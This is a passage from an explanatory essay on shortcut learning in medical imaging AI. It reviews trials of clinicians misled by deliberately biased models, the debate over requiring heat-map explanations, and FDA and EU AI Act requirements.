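Many of these tests need no special access, yet most researchers don't run them. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a 2024 scoping review by Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, went through 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and analysed 37 in detail. It groups detection methods by whether they centre on the model, centre on the data, or use uncertainty and bias. The remedies it covers include altering the data, separating or suppressing features inside the network, and building in medical knowledge.

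Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues conclude that most current machine-learning studies in medical imaging do not test for shortcuts or report on them, and they call for more rigorous validation, standard benchmarks and automated detection tools. Their figure of 37 out of 173 does not measure how often studies test for shortcuts, because their review searched for papers about the problem.

Ordinary validation doesn't reliably catch shortcuts. Developers often split one dataset into training, validation and test sets, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out that all three often contain the same spurious correlations. Developers use the validation set to choose between versions of a model, so a shortcut can affect which version they release. On the constructed set, a developer choosing by accuracy would pick the drain rule over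 the model that uses the lung edge.

### Do clinicians notice a biased model?

A doctor using a model might catch a shortcut that its developers missed. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest radiographs. They judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

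Two of the nine cases came without AI, to measure baseline accuracy. Six came with a model's predictions, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see predictions alone.

The explanations were heat maps laid over the radiographs. Some models were reasonably accurate, but the researchers had deliberately biased others. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heat map for this bias, which highlights bones instead of lungs because low bone density is a sign of age.

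Baseline accuracy was 73%. The table shows how far it changed, in percentage points:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians who had recognised the biased models and ignored them would have stayed at about 73% accuracy. Clinicians shown heat maps lost only 2.2 points less than those without them. Heat maps were also associated with 1.5 points more accuracy when the model was sound, so there is little sign that they specifically helped people detect the bias. Most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have.

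Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faults to be obvious, so the model focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. They had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the predictions. The result fits the dog-breed study, in which people who were not warned about shortcuts did not reject the faulty models.

The trial was limited by its web survey format and its younger-than-average participants, and people who know more about AI might have understood the heat maps better. Each participant saw only six patients with AI predictions, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. An auditor who looked at several hundred maps from the same model would see highlighted bones repeatedly.

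Clinicians also follow bad advice from AI when they should know better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. As *Augmentation or erosion?* reports, experience helped but did not solve the problem:

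| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures show that a radiologist's own reading is a weak safeguard against a faulty model. They don't measure how much harm such advice does in practice, because real products may be wrong less often.

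Other studies disagree about whether explanations improve accuracy. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Those given heat maps with the AI's predictions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those given only the predictions. They were also more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones.

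A study of 35 neurosurgeons found much less benefit. Their accuracy on 25 brain MRI scans was 82.5% without AI, then 87.7% with AI predictions, and then 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps as well, according to the 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* The last increase was not statistically significant. Only eight of the studies in that review (15.7%) had a low risk of bias.

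The type of explanation and the reader's experience may account for some of the disagreement. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises work by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations of features in the individual image than with comparisons to typical examples. They also became more receptive to the AI's advice, which helps only when the advice is right. Gaube and colleagues found that less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experts did not benefit significantly.

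*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, found 11 studies out of 57 in which clinicians' trust matched how good the AI was. Relevant, high-quality explanations were among the things that helped. But three of the 11 also reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

Most of this research tests whether a doctor can recognise a wrong answer, but a model that relies on a shortcut is often right. In the constructed set, the drain rule diagnoses a pneumothorax 200 times and is correct 160 times. When a doctor sees a heat map centred on the drain, the patient usually does have a pneumothorax, so the doctor has little reason to object. When the rule misses an untreated patient, the image contains no drain for the heat map to highlight.

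Some experiments also can't show whether an explanation exposes a fault. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians received safe and deliberately unsafe recommendations, but the explanations for a given patient were the same in both cases. Physicians therefore could not have used a difference in the explanations to tell safe advice from unsafe advice.

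### Should explanations be a condition of clinical use?

Quinn and colleagues argue that healthcare should mandate transparency in every aspect of a model's design and validation. Without it, they say, errors and biases are hard to detect, clinicians have little reason to trust the model, and patients can't discuss the reasons for a recommendation. They think explaining a black box afterwards isn't enough, because the explanations can be unreliable. Rudin holds a similar view and wants directly readable models for high-stakes decisions.

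Yoon and colleagues want interpretability to be a primary requirement alongside evidence that a model works, partly because it affects who is responsible for errors. Suppose a model mistakes COVID-19 for a common cold and a doctor sends home a patient who needed a ventilator. If the doctor could see that the model's reasoning was faulty, they are at least partly to blame. If nobody could see it, the people who developed and validated the model bear more of the blame. Interpretability therefore matters for accountability, but it could also shift blame to doctors for faults that, judging by the *JAMA* trial, they often fail to notice.

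The best-known opposing paper is *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam. They argue that current explanations can't justify a decision about an individual patient, and recommend relying on rigorous validation instead. Oakden-Rayner also led the study that found the chest-drain shortcut without an explanation method.

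*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises the main reason, which is that a user often can't tell whether the explanation for one patient is sensible and falls back on intuition. Explanations may still be useful for studying how a model behaves in general. Even an accurate account of how a model reached its answer doesn't show that the answer is right.

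Cinà and colleagues largely accept this for images, because a highlighted area doesn't show what the model recognised. They think patient records are different because each value has a clear meaning. A doctor who learns that a prediction depended on a patient's glucose and body mass index can judge whether that makes sense. This is an advantage, but it helps most when the fault looks strange, which was true of the asthma effect but not of the kidney-test curve.

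They also argue for using both explanation and validation. Developers should validate every model thoroughly, but explanations can first expose clinically implausible models that aren't worth an expensive trial. Validation alone can also miss shortcuts that work at every hospital.

Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations for bedside use, arguing that people rely on explanations from human experts even though these often don't match how the experts reached their conclusions. They suggest ways to reduce over-reliance, such as making doctors record their own judgement or wait 30 seconds before they see the AI's recommendation. However, they accept that post hoc explanations may not reliably reveal spurious correlations. Their defence therefore mostly concerns helping doctors use a model well, and gives little support to using heat maps to check for shortcuts.

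The case for explanations is stronger when the user is an auditor. Cinà and colleagues discuss the view that these techniques may help trained developers and auditors but be dangerous in the hands of untrained users. They reply that different users need different techniques. An auditor has time to review many patients' cases and can test a suspicion before acting on it. *From Explainable to Explained AI* recommends such testing, in which researchers propose an explanation of what the model does, try to disprove it, and revise it.

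An auditor can test whether a model relies on a drain by removing it from 100 X-rays and measuring how the predictions change. A doctor with one patient can't run that test, so if a heat map highlights a drain, the doctor has to decide whether to trust the prediction without it. It therefore seems reasonable to give auditors explanation tools without requiring a heat map beside every diagnosis.

Grote likewise treats opacity as a problem partly because it makes models harder to audit. He adds that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new settings. A transparent model can still depend on local clinical habits, and an opaque model may avoid depending on them if it was trained on very varied data.

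### What the rules require

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers AI-enabled devices from design to maintenance. In July 2026 the agency still listed it as a draft with non-binding recommendations, so it can't require developers to test for shortcuts.

The University of Michigan says FDA guidance also asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review it. The *JAMA* trial tested a version of this safeguard, which did little to protect clinicians from the biased models.

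The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a manufacturer describes in advance how it intends to change a device and how it will check the result. Such a plan could make it easier to repair a shortcut by retraining. But retraining can also introduce a new shortcut, so an audit of the original version may not hold for the retrained version.

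US law also gives some developers a reason to provide explanations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, but a tool that predicts risk from patient records might qualify. Yoon and colleagues note that it is unclear how fully a professional has to understand the model, and that the exemption seems to move responsibility from the developer to the clinician.

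This condition concerns whether clinicians can review a recommendation, and a developer could meet it without testing for shortcuts. For a pneumonia model, a list of the patient's risk factors might seem like an adequate basis for the recommendation. A doctor could agree with every item and still not know that the model gives asthmatics a low risk score because earlier doctors treated them aggressively.

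The European Union's AI Act sets transparency requirements, and stricter duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases, which might reveal a shortcut, but it doesn't prescribe a test for shortcuts.

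Cinà and colleagues think explanation techniques may be too immature for regulators to make them a hard requirement. They suggest that regulators allow any technique but ask developers to justify their choice. For shortcuts, asking for test results would be more useful. A regulator could require developers to report a pneumothorax model's accuracy in patients without chest drains, and a hospital could check that figure using only the model's outputs.
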